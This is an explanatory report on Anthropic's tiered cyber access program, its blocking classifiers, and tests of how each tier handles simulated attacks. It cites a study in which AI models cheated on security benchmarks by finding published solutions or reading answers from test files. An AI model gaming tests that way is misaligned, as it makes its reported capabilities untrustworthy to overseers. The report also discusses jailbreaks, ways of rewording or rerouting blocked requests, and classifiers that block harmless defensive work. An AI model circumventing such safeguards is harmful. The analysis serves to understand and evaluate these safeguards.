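# Anthropic's Expanded Cyber Verification Program and Project Glasswing's 129,000 Verified Vulnerabilities

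## What did Anthropic announce on October 6, 2026, and what led to it?

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models, runs the Cyber Verification Program (CVP). The program gives security professionals access to those models with fewer restrictions on hacking-related work, once Anthropic has checked who they are and what they do. On October 6, 2026, Anthropic replaced the program's single level of access with three tiers. It also merged the program with Project Glasswing, which had given selected organizations its strongest models for finding software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), every tier includes Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with new models to follow. The tiers, called Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access, permit progressively more offensive work, and Glasswing's existing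 members move into the last. Anthropic also announced that Glasswing's partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to the Reuters report *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) in Claims Journal.

### Flaws, exploits and filters

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use to do something the owner did not permit. OpenBSD, an operating system that is known for tight security and runs firewalls and other critical infrastructure, had one for 27 years. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the program's home page, explains that the flaw let an attacker remotely crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. An exploit is the code or sequence of steps that uses a vulnerability, in this case whatever the attacker must send over the connection to crash the machine.

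Serious attacks often require several flaws used together. Claude Mythos Preview, which found the OpenBSD flaw, also linked several flaws in the Linux kernel, the software at the core of most of the world's servers. Together, they would let an attacker with an ordinary user account take complete control of the machine.

A zero-day is a flaw that the software's developers don't know about, so they have had zero days to repair it. The OpenBSD flaw stopped being a zero-day when Anthropic reported it to the maintainers, who then patched it. Flaws that become public usually get a number in the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) catalogue, so that a software vendor and its customers can be sure they mean the same flaw. Analysts also count flaws by their CVEs. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security firm VulnCheck, tallies the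 entries that trace back to Anthropic. A company that repairs a flaw in its own internal code often files no CVE, so the number of CVEs can differ widely from the number of flaws found.

Work on vulnerabilities is dual use, meaning useful for both defense and attack. The surest way for an engineer to confirm a report of the OpenBSD flaw is to crash a test machine with it, and the engineer then has a working attack. The overlap starts earlier, with the search for flaws. In explaining the safeguards on one of its models, Anthropic gave the example of scanning a codebase for flaws, which defenders do to protect their own code and attackers may do before an attack. Both can word the request identically, and the code doesn't show who is asking or whether they have permission.

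Anthropic's main barrier against misuse is the blocking classifier, a separate model that checks requests and answers and stops those it assigns to a forbidden category. In the months before October, the company used two such categories, described in *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or copying data from a network on a mass scale, have almost no defensive purpose, and CVP approval did not allow them. High-risk dual uses, such as exploiting a vulnerability or building offensive tools, have legitimate purposes. The classifiers blocked these by default, but a defender could apply for an exemption.

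A block looks like a software error to the user. Security researcher Helton reproduced one from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*. The message cited the usage policy, linked to the CVP's application form and recommended an older Claude model for repeated refusals. Anthropic approved Helton for dual-use work a few days after Helton applied.

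### April: a withheld model and a filtered one

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026, together with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it declined to release publicly. The 12 launch partners included Anthropic itself and seven large technology companies: Google, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom. The others were the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. Over 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for participants and $4 million in donations to open-source security organizations. It expected the partners to search their own systems and open-source code for flaws, and to carry out penetration tests, which are authorized simulated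 attacks.

Anthropic gave several reasons for holding the model back. Within a few weeks, and with almost no human steering, Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Many flaws had survived for years only because few people had the skill to find and exploit them, and releasing the model to everyone would remove that protection. Anthropic expected such capabilities to spread before long, possibly to developers less committed to safety. It also lacked safeguards to detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. Defenders who got the model first would have time to fix software before attackers had anything comparable.

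Outsiders could check only part of this in April. Anthropic published technical details of some flaws that maintainers had already patched. One was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used program for encoding and decoding video. Automated testing tools had run the flawed line of code five million times without catching the problem. For many of the unpatched flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that can later prove a document existed on a given date without revealing its contents. That protected people who were still running the flawed software, but outsiders largely had to take the figure of "thousands" on trust. The unveiling still caused alarm. Claims Journal recalled fears that AI could hack software before anyone had secured it.

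Anthropic first promised the CVP in a footnote to the Glasswing launch, for security professionals whose legitimate work would be obstructed by its new cyber safeguards. It planned to try those safeguards on a less capable model before releasing any model as strong as Mythos. The less capable model, Claude Opus 4.7, came out the week after the launch, with safeguards that automatically detected and blocked prohibited and high-risk requests. During training, Anthropic had also experimented with ways to reduce the model's cyber skills specifically. The CVP opened alongside Opus 4.7 for people who wanted to use the model for vulnerability research, penetration testing or red-teaming, in which a team plays the attacker with the owner's permission. AppSec Santa (2026) puts the program's start two weeks before April 30.

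Anyone "experiencing cyber blocks" on legitimate work could apply to this first CVP for an adjustment, using Anthropic's form, *Cyber Use Case*. Organizations with a zero-data-retention arrangement, under which Anthropic does not store their exchanges with Claude, were not eligible at first. The program was free, and by July Anthropic was aiming to answer within two business days. According to Anthropic's current help page, *Cyber Verification Program*, the program had a single level of access, which came to cover Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.

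No Mythos model was on that list. From April to October, defenders could get past the usual limits in two ways. Glasswing offered the strongest model to a small group of organizations that Anthropic had selected, while the CVP offered weaker models with looser filters to applicants who passed a check.

### Why a short list was not enough

By May, Glasswing's partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity, and several had told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organizations to the roughly 50 it had started with. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the new organizations were in more than 15 countries and in industries barely represented in the first group, including power, water, healthcare and communications. It estimated that for most partners, a major attack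 on their code could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had also received access.

In the same post, Anthropic said it expected many other AI developers to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they could release them without safeguards against misuse. To prepare, hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, but even the expanded Glasswing had only about 200 members. General release would have reached everyone, but it required safeguards strong enough to stop attackers and precise enough to let defenders through. Anthropic wrote that it had not yet developed such safeguards and that, to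 its knowledge, no other AI developer had either. In the meantime, it intended to expand the CVP so that many more organizations could use Mythos-class capabilities for specific defensive tasks.

One week later, on June 9, Anthropic released a Mythos-class model for general use after all. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. The model came in two versions. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone, but the system passed queries that touched on cybersecurity to the less capable Opus 4.8, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with some safeguards removed. It went to Glasswing members as an upgrade to Mythos Preview, according to Constellation Research's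 *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

The release can be squared with the June 2 statement. Anthropic had said that the hard part was making safeguards both strong and precise, and with Fable 5 it gave up a good deal of precision. The company did not intend to block all security work, but in August it described Fable 5 as blocking dual-use cyber work, which includes much of what professional defenders do. General release therefore left those defenders about where they had been, and in one respect worse off, because they could now buy a far more capable model but the capabilities they wanted were blocked.

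It also left Anthropic to decide who got that part. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), published the same day, said the leading AI companies were converging on selective access as a strategy. Security firms had long competed on talent, data and infrastructure, and now they also competed on access to models. The US government soon showed that it could also decide who got access. An export-control directive suspended both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations only after the government approved.

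On August 21, Anthropic promised in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) to expand the CVP in the coming weeks, beginning with broader dual-use work on Opus and Sonnet, with access to Mythos-class models to follow. It also announced the Defender Advantage Fund, which offered $35 million in Claude credits to organizations that help open-source projects with their security. The credits were for patching flaws in widely used projects, automating scanning and patching, and experimenting with ways to make software resistant to whole classes of attack.

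The August post also described a way to share Mythos's abilities without giving users direct access to the model. Anthropic argued that the risk is greatest when users have direct access and can try to steer the model toward harm, and that someone who receives only a finished patch or security alert can do much less with it. So it let business customers run Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's own code and suggests repairs for a human to approve. It also began working with security companies to build the model into their products. This arrangement suits teams that want a list of flaws and fixes, but it does little for penetration testers, who have to show that a flaw can be exploited and so need output that these products withhold.

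### September to November: the merger and what followed

Glasswing had existed because Anthropic's Mythos models, which only vetted users could access, were better at hacking than anything else the company made. Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released for general sale on September 22, removed much of the technical basis for running two programs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, a report on the model's tests and risks, states that the new model equaled or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber evaluation in the document. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* shows modest leads on two cybersecurity benchmarks. With its safeguards off, Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% on CyScenarioBench, against 61.7% for Mythos 5.1, and 81.3% on CVE Rediscovery, against 78.3%.

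Opus 5.5 therefore had to rely more on its safeguards. Anthropic gave it the ones developed for its most capable models, according to *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026). The company also chose a "temporarily wider safety margin" against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its limits. A wider margin blocks more attackers but also more legitimate users, and Anthropic acknowledged that it still had to reduce its classifiers' rate of false positives, or blocks on harmless work. Sonnet 5.5 followed on September 28. According to *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5* (Constantin, 2026), it was the first Sonnet with the cyber limits that Anthropic had reserved for its best models. Sonnet 5 must already have had some kind of blocks, though, since the first CVP existed to relax them.

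Anthropic merged the programs on October 6, citing the dual-use problem. It said its generally available models, including Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.1, have conservative safeguards that "block most cyber work" because the same skills serve defenders and attackers. But it said defenders also need the most powerful capabilities to secure their systems. If both are true, a single setting for all customers will either hold back defenders or help attackers, so the company has to find out who its customers are.

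Anthropic tells customers that they do not need the CVP for everyday secure development, such as reviewing code, patching known issues or sorting through security alerts. The blocks apply to work closer to an attack, such as validating an exploit or running an authorized penetration test. The claim about blocking is probably fair for people who do that work all day, but it overstates the obstacle for most programmers.

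Glasswing is better evidence that defenders need stronger models than that they need looser filters. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic says that was over ten times as many as Mozilla had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Lighter filtering is unlikely to explain the difference, because Opus 4.6 came out before Anthropic introduced automatic cyber blocking with Opus 4.7. The case for relaxing the filters is that a tester whose request the classifier blocks gets no help with it, however capable the model is.

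On October 8, two days after the merger, Anthropic (2026) launched the Cyber Mission, a longer-term effort to support defenders who are short of staff and money, starting with two projects. The Critical Infrastructure Defense Program provides models, on-site engineers and research on attackers to those who protect operational technology, the computer systems that run physical equipment such as power grids and waterworks. OSS Scanner offers open-source projects free, regular security scans. At the launch, Anthropic conceded that Glasswing's partners had found many vulnerabilities but had not yet achieved "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk."

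On November 9, Anthropic released the first new Mythos model since the merger. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes one underlying model, again offered in two forms, with Fable 5.2 for all users and Mythos 5.2 for organizations that pass verification. All three CVP tiers now include Mythos 5.2. It costs $8 per million input tokens (words or pieces of words) and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of the $25 and $125 that Anthropic set in April for Glasswing participants who had used up their Mythos Preview credits.

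## What may each access tier do that an ordinary user may not?

Code review, patching and alert sorting need no CVP approval. Anthropic said in October that every user can also ask its generally available models for threat modeling (working out in advance how someone might attack a system) and for a search of their own source code for vulnerabilities. Malware analysis, like exploit validation, may trigger the classifiers. People covered by a CVP tier can work directly with the Mythos models, which ordinary customers cannot do, and the classifiers block fewer of their requests.

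### The default

Under the first CVP, approval from Anthropic unlocked high-risk dual uses but not prohibited ones. Penetration testers knew from this when to apply, but programmers had to guess how milder uses would be treated. When Fable 5 returned from its suspension, Anthropic published a fuller scheme for that model, which added two milder categories.

Benign uses include debugging, repairing known flaws, setting up firewalls, investigating a break-in and taking malware apart to see how it works. Low-risk dual uses mainly serve defense but can also help an attacker, such as scanning publicly accessible systems or finding flaws that other tools can already find. High-risk dual uses are getting into a system by an unexpected route, gaining higher privileges there, moving on to other machines and writing exploits, all of which are a penetration tester's daily work. Prohibited uses include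 ransomware and other malware, sabotage of physical processes such as power or water supply, and attacks on the internet's backbone.

Anthropic prohibited techniques that it judged far more useful to attackers than to defenders. It acknowledged that defenders regularly use some of them, such as evading antivirus software, but blocked them because they can do great harm and are often used in real attacks. Whether a high-risk dual use is legitimate depends on who is asking and what permission they have, so Anthropic planned to block such work on Fable 5 until it could better restrict access to users it knew to be legitimate.

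Anthropic also gave Fable 5 a wider safety margin than earlier models, so its classifiers block a large fraction of low-risk dual-use work and some harmless work.

Anthropic has since changed its rule on searching for flaws. On Fable 5 it tried to block only "high-uplift" searches, meaning those for flaws that other widely available models could not find. That approach is sensible, because refusing help that anyone can get elsewhere protects nobody, but it requires the classifier to estimate how hard a flaw is to find before anyone has found it. The right answer also changes whenever a competitor releases a better model.

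Anthropic set a simpler rule for Opus 5, which followed in July. Every user may search source code, the text that programmers write, but the classifiers block searches of compiled binaries, the machine-readable files that customers install. A program's owner normally has its source code, while an outsider often has only the binary. The rule works less well for open-source software, because an attacker can download the source code as easily as a maintainer can.

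SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic expected Opus 5's classifiers to intervene about 85 percent less often than Fable 5's, although they still blocked penetration testing and exploit generation. Opus 5.5 enforces the same policy as Opus 5, according to Anthropic, but its wider safety margin probably reversed some of that reduction.

A block does not always end the conversation. In Anthropic's own apps, requests blocked on Opus 5 go to the older Opus 4.8, and Sonnet 5.5 visibly switches to Sonnet 5 for higher-risk cyber requests, as Constantin reported. Users of Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 can turn off automatic switching. A block then pauses the conversation, and they can reword the request or send it to a weaker model themselves. The weaker model might also block the request, since Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 have their own cyber blocks.

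Judging by Anthropic's billing rules, its cyber classifiers presumably block harmless requests more often than its classifiers for biology, copying Claude's abilities, and frontier AI development. If one of those other classifiers blocks a request before Claude begins to answer, the customer may still have to pay. Anthropic explained that false positives were rarest in these categories as of September. It doesn't charge for requests blocked on cyber grounds at the same point.

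### The three tiers

All three tiers include the same models, but higher tiers have looser safeguards. Anthropic's current terms are as follows.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Malware analysis, incident response, security operations, detection engineering, ranking and confirming vulnerabilities | Authorized penetration tests and red teaming, adversary emulation, building exploits and offensive tools | Authorized attacks on critical infrastructure to test it, research into the most severe techniques |
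| Intended users | Security teams, other staff who regularly do security work, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, bug bounty hunters, individual researchers | Penetration testing firms, in-house red teams | Teams that must test critical systems, such as flight operating systems, power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who may apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
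| Plans | Pro, Max, Ultra, Team, Enterprise, API | Enterprise, API | Enterprise, API |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |

Defense Access covers the work of people who protect systems, such as incident responders, who investigate and contain break-ins, and detection engineers, who write the rules that monitoring software uses to recognize them. Anthropic never meant to block most of this work. Its list of benign uses for Fable 5 already included incident response, log analysis and malware analysis, and it considered any block on them a probable false positive. For much of this work, Defense Access therefore spares approved users from mistaken blocks by the classifiers. The clearest new permission is validation, which means showing that a suspected flaw is real.

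Individuals need a paid plan. Pro subscribers must also buy usage credits to use Mythos, while Max and Ultra subscribers can use up to half of their weekly allowance on Mythos and Fable models combined. Anthropic suggests that organizations give Defense Access to most of their security staff, along with developers and others whose work is related to security. On a Team plan, approval applies to every user, so a company can't limit access to selected employees.

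With Red Team Access, Claude will help build the attack itself. For instance, it will help with adversary emulation, which means copying a particular hacking group's known methods to see whether the defenders notice. An organization can add only members of the team it named in its application. In the Claude Console, where developers manage their use of the API, every administrator also takes up a seat. If the organization exceeds its seat limit, all its workspaces lose CVP access until it is back within the limit.

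Excluding individuals from this tier matters most to bug bounty hunters, who look for flaws in other companies' software for rewards. Under the first CVP, approved users could get help with exploitation as well as validation. Those who joined then keep their old terms on the older models. On the newer models, a researcher working alone can get Claude's help to confirm a flaw but not to develop exploits. Anthropic's tier descriptions don't define where confirming a flaw ends and developing an exploit begins, so it is unclear how much this limits these researchers.

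Specialized Access is for testing systems whose failure could hurt many people. Anthropic's list of high-risk uses for Fable 5 already named several of these systems separately from ordinary penetration tests, including industrial control systems, the core of the telephone network, and the systems that move money between banks. Whether an organization needs the tier depends on the work it does, so running a power grid does not by itself qualify a company. Anthropic says most infrastructure organizations that work on defense do not need it. Defense Access fits a utility's security staff, who watch for intruders and close the security gaps they find. Anthropic advises organizations with Specialized Access to reserve it for the small group whose work the classifiers still block under Red Team Access.

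Anthropic is moving all Project Glasswing members to Specialized Access, and they don't need new approval for the current models. In April, Anthropic expected them to search code, run penetration tests, test compiled programs without the source code, and secure endpoints (the laptops, servers and other devices on a network). Under the new tiers, little of this work requires Specialized Access unless the system being tested is critical infrastructure.

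Some members do look after such systems. By August, Anthropic was working with the US government to bring in more organizations that protect critical infrastructure. For the rest, the most likely reason for the move is that a lower tier might have taken away permissions they already had. A member with hundreds of engineers on the work would need more than 25 seats, but one organization can hold several tiers and assign them by team.

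### What stays forbidden in every tier

No tier allows extortion, election interference, physical damage, denial-of-service attacks (which knock a system offline) or the mass destruction of data or devices. Anthropic also prohibits any request with stated malicious intent, but it has to rely on identity checks and monitoring to deal with users who hide their intent. Anthropic's Usage Policy, its general rules for customers, still applies in full.

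This list is shorter than the one for Fable 5, which also prohibited developing malware of any kind, evading security software, and setting up covert channels to control hacked machines. Red Team Access may now permit some of these activities, since a team can hardly imitate a real hacking group without them. But Anthropic presents the list for the tiers as a set of examples, so the omission does not prove that they are allowed.

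Some banned acts closely resemble permitted work. Using the OpenBSD flaw to crash a stranger's server is a denial-of-service attack, while crashing a test machine with it presumably counts as validation. A team with permission to test a power grid may try to reach the controls but may not use them to damage equipment.

The CVP loosens only the cyber safeguards. Safeguards in other fields, such as biology, are the same in every tier. A drug company's red team could get help breaking into the company's laboratory network, but no extra help with the biology it found there. Classifiers will also still block some work that a user's tier permits, and Claude's safety training can lead it to refuse requests that no classifier has blocked. Anthropic says it is trying to reduce both problems.

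### One flaw, from the source code to the power grid

Suppose a company sells software that lets technicians log in to machines remotely, and one of its customers runs a power grid. A bug in the login code lets a stranger log in without a password.

Without an access tier, a programmer at the company can ask Opus 5.5 to look for such mistakes in the source code and to repair this one if it finds it. An outside researcher who has only the installed program would have to search the binary, and the default classifiers block such searches. Anthropic's tier descriptions don't mention binaries, but malware analysts work largely on compiled programs, so Defense Access probably covers at least some of these searches.

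The company could ship the patch now, but a model's report is only a candidate finding until someone has checked it, and a company with hundreds of them has to decide which to repair first. So the security team sets up a test copy of the software and asks Claude to help show that a stranger can log in. This step is called validation, and it needs Defense Access if the classifiers block it.

Next, the company's red team wants to know how much damage an intruder could do. With permission from whoever is responsible for the systems, the team has Claude turn the flaw into a reliable exploit, uses it to enter the company's own network, and tries to reach the customer database from there. This requires Red Team Access. The test can reveal weaknesses that patching the login code would not fix, such as a database that allows access from any machine on the network.

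The grid operator is more worried that someone could get from the login software to the systems that control its substations. Its own testers need Specialized Access if they want to attempt that with Claude's help. The operator can patch this particular flaw without any access tier, and if the classifiers interrupt a search of its logs for earlier break-ins, Defense Access should be enough.

### Working for customers

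In this example, every organization tests its own systems, which Anthropic calls internal use. By default, a tier covers only internal use. This includes testing an organization's own code, products and infrastructure, as well as bug bounty research and reporting done independently rather than for a client. If the grid operator hired an outside firm to run its test, the firm would need Specialized Access in its own name and a second approval for external use. Anthropic requires a separate application for each service or product, and sorts the services and products into three types by how directly the customer can use the model.

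In a managed service, the provider's staff use Claude on code or systems that the customer owns or operates. The customer receives finished work that the staff have reviewed, such as a report of findings or a patched program. The customer never gives Claude instructions or sees its raw output. Most penetration testing firms would apply under this heading, and Anthropic has accepted applications since October.

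Anthropic treats anything a provider builds on the model for customers to use as a product, even if customers can only start a scan or change its settings. A product is constrained if customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. A scanner that returns only a list of suggested patches could qualify. In October, Anthropic was not yet reviewing any products. It has since begun accepting applications for constrained products, but only for defensive work under Defense Access and only if the provider lets Anthropic retain data.

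Every other product for customers counts as unconstrained, including a chat assistant that takes a customer's own questions. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for these products because it considers the risk greatest when users can steer the model directly. The restriction also prevents a gap in the vetting, since Anthropic would have checked the company that sells the assistant but not the people using it.

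The rules matter most to security vendors, some of which joined the program early. Cycode, which sells tools for securing software development, announced that it had gained access to Claude's full dual-use capabilities under the first CVP. Under the October terms, a vendor approved for a tier can use Claude on its own code immediately but needs another approval to use that access for customers. Until then, it has to keep the two kinds of work separate. In the Claude Console, it can run customer traffic through a separate workspace without CVP access. A Team plan doesn't offer this separation, so Anthropic tells vendors on that plan not to serve customers from the approved organization until Anthropic has cleared the service or product.

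## How well do the tiered safeguards separate defense from attack in tests?

Anthropic tested the tiers by having Claude Opus 5.5 attempt simulated cyberattacks under different safeguard settings. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports the results. Without CVP access, the classifiers blocked all 50 tasks at the first prompt. They blocked 46 under Defense Access and none under Red Team Access, where the model completed 34, the same share as with no safeguards.

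Defense Access therefore still stops most attempts at a full attack, and Red Team Access removes that barrier. Because the tasks were attacks, the test doesn't measure how often the classifiers also stop legitimate defensive work.

### What the model had to do

The tasks come from CyScenarioBench, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) made by Irregular, a firm that evaluates the hacking abilities of AI models. According to Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, the designers start from a real security incident and work out which decisions the attacker faced and what stood in the way. They turn these into an attack tree, a diagram of the possible routes to a goal and the conditions for each step. For example, to copy a customer database, an attacker might need either the database password or control of the server, each with its own conditions. The designers then build a new computer network that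 presents the same kinds of decisions.

The networks have realistic operating systems and applications, and monitoring tools that react to intruders. They include company websites, login portals and internal wikis, with outdated systems and misconfigurations for the model to find. Simulated employees reply to messages, and some are easier to fool than others. In some scenarios, the model has to pick out a password from a meeting recording.

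Irregular wants to measure what it calls orchestration, the ability to combine many steps into one attack. For instance, after stealing a password, the model has to work out which machines the password opens. It then has to decide whether to move to one of them or dig deeper into the current one, without alerting the monitoring tools. If it is wrong about the network, it has to notice and change its plan.

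Irregular tests models at three levels: a single skill, a sequence of steps along one branch of the tree, and a full attack with several possible routes. It also records why attempts fail, such as losing track of earlier information or following a plan into a dead end. Anthropic's published scores are just solve rates, presumably the share of attempts that reached the goal, with no credit for partial progress.

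Irregular acknowledges that the scenarios are artificial, since no simulation fully reproduces the defenses and people of a real company. The scenarios also don't fully cover attacks by several models working together. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a newer benchmark that avoids some of the artificiality by having models attack real mobile devices, databases and networks. Nobody plants flaws in these systems or tells the model where to look.

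### Why puzzles were no longer enough

Older security benchmarks mostly consist of short, separate puzzles, and leading models now solve most of them. Scores on Cybench, a widely used set, rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025, according to Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*. A test that most strong models pass is of little use for judging which of them is more dangerous.

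Some of the passes on such tests weren't genuine either. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 security tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 attempts. Under the basic instructions, 37.1% of passes involved cheating, such as finding a published solution online or reading the answer from the test's own files. Excluding those passes lowered the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. Explicit warnings reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it. Irregular builds its scenarios from scratch and keeps them private, so a model can't look up a published solution, but it could in principle still find the answer in the test's own systems.

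Irregular also argues that isolated tasks underestimate the risk from AI models, because a model may do well on each task and still fail to combine them. That is a good reason to test whole attacks, but it implies that isolated tasks overestimate the risk. A model that can write an exploit and search a network, but can't do one after the other, is less dangerous than its scores on the separate tasks suggest.

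Other testers have also moved to longer scenarios. The UK government's AI Security Institute built a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system, described in *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. But long scenarios may not stay difficult. In December, Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest test network the institute had built.

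### What each tier let through

| Safeguard setting | Tasks blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No CVP access | 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 | At most 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 |
| No safeguards | 0 | 34 |

Judging whether the safeguards separate defense from attack requires knowing the share of legitimate work they block, since a classifier that blocked every request would also have stopped all 50 attacks. For Defense Access, Anthropic could give the model malware to analyze, break-ins to investigate and suspected flaws to confirm, and count the interruptions. Blocking 46 of 50 attacks would be a sign of precision if there were few interruptions, but would only show that the classifiers are strict if there were many.

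When the classifiers blocked an attack at the first prompt, they recognized it from the opening request alone. That is a good result against people who openly ask for help with an attack, but weaker evidence about people who hide what they are doing. Anthropic studies that case separately by having testers try to defeat the safeguards. In the system card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic judged the model's cyber safeguards about as robust as those on Fable 5.1 and reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

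"Critical" is the top of a five-level scale that Anthropic proposed in draft form after Fable 5 returned from its suspension. A jailbreak's level depends on how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily attackers can find it. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic's finding does not rule out less severe jailbreaks that are still useful to an attacker.

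The tier results suggest that someone who got Defense Access under false pretenses would still be blocked from most full attacks, but could get Claude's help to confirm flaws, which the tier permits. With Red Team Access, the same person would have a model that can finish about two in three of these attacks.

Under Red Team Access, the classifiers stopped nothing, so the 16 failures came from the limits of the model or the test setup. A determined user might succeed more than 34 times. On its own test networks, the AI Security Institute found that models got further with more computation per attempt. Each time the computing budget was multiplied by the same factor, the models gained roughly the same amount of progress, and the institute saw no leveling off.

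This test can't show what Specialized Access adds, because Red Team Access already allowed all 50 tasks. Any work that Red Team Access still blocks, such as some testing of critical infrastructure, must not have been among them.

Anthropic said the evaluations gave it confidence that it could safely offer advanced cyber capabilities to more defenders, according to The Hacker News. The results give that claim some support for Defense Access. They also show that the classifiers no longer hinder testers with Red Team Access, but the safety of that access depends on who receives it.

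### Fifty tasks, or fewer tasks repeated?

The 50 tasks that The Hacker News mentions may be repeated attempts at a smaller number of scenarios. When Anthropic tested Opus 5 in July, it used only nine CyScenarioBench challenges, according to onyxdigital's blog post *It was in the system card*. The average solve rates were 3.3% for Sonnet 5, 24.4% for Opus 4.8, 33.7% for Opus 5 and 47.0% for Mythos 5. A single attempt at each of nine challenges could only produce multiples of about 11%, so unless Anthropic gave partial credit, it must have run each challenge several times.

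Fifty is not a multiple of nine, so Anthropic probably changed either the selection of challenges or the way it repeated them. The October figures could reflect either ten scenarios with five attempts each or 50 different scenarios. Anthropic's earlier practice makes repeated attempts more likely, but these figures aren't enough to confirm that.

How much the Defense Access result shows depends on whether the 50 attempts were separate tasks. If they were, and were representative of attacks of this kind, the true block rate would probably be between 81% and 98%. If they were ten scenarios with five attempts each, all four misses could have come from one scenario. Defense Access would then have blocked nine kinds of attack every time and let the tenth through on four of five attempts. An attacker who knew which kind that was would find the tier much more useful than the average block rate suggests.

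### The skills behind the safeguards

The default safeguards have to restrain a very capable model. Opus 5.5 caught up with Mythos 5.1 on cyber tests three weeks after Mythos 5.1 came out. When Anthropic introduced Mythos 5.1 and its general-release version, Fable 5.1, on September 1, it said they had the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model it had released. Mythos 5.1 was well ahead of Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests in the Mythos 5.1 system card.

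Opus 5.5's 67.6% on CyScenarioBench was also about double Opus 5's score from some two months earlier, if Anthropic kept the scenarios comparable. Both models ran with safeguards off.

The increase need not come from training on hacking. Anthropic described Opus 5 as a general-purpose model with no specific training for cyber tasks, and attributed its cyber skills to general improvement. If that is also true of later models, Anthropic can't easily make them better at programming without also making them better at hacking, and the safeguards will have to contain greater hacking ability with each release.

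Anthropic saw no indication that Opus 5.5 could develop novel offensive capabilities. This is more reassuring about new kinds of attack than about ordinary ones. Attackers often succeed with familiar methods, and Irregular bases its scenarios on real incidents.

### How often the safeguards stop harmless work

Anthropic knew when it launched Fable 5 in June that the model's wide safety margin would block some harmless work. CyberScoop quoted the company's admission that the safeguards were "stricter than would be ideal."

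In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi estimated that the safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and work on frontier AI models together stop something like 5% of a user's ordinary queries. Since attackers are rare, nearly all of those queries must have been harmless. If one query in a thousand were malicious and the safeguards stopped 50 in a thousand, at least 49 of the 50 would be false positives.

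thezvi still thought the trade acceptable. Anthropic wasn't offering a Fable with fewer interruptions, so the realistic alternative was to use the weaker Opus model for everything. The argument is fair for a public release, where Anthropic knows little about each user. It is weaker for the CVP, since Anthropic has checked the users and can relax the safeguards for them.

False positives can be much more common in long programming jobs. On one coding benchmark, the classifiers triggered 42% of the time with Fable 5 and 5% with Opus 5, according to thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*. The Fable 5 figure is probably high partly because a long job gives the classifiers many chances to trigger. If each of 100 steps had a 1% chance of a false alarm, about 63% of jobs would have at least one. A person asking occasional questions would hardly notice that error rate, but it could interrupt most investigations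 by an AI agent working through a compromised network.

Anthropic has since reduced false positives, but not steadily. It reported that Fable 5.1's safeguards produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. The wider margin on Opus 5.5 probably increased false positives again.

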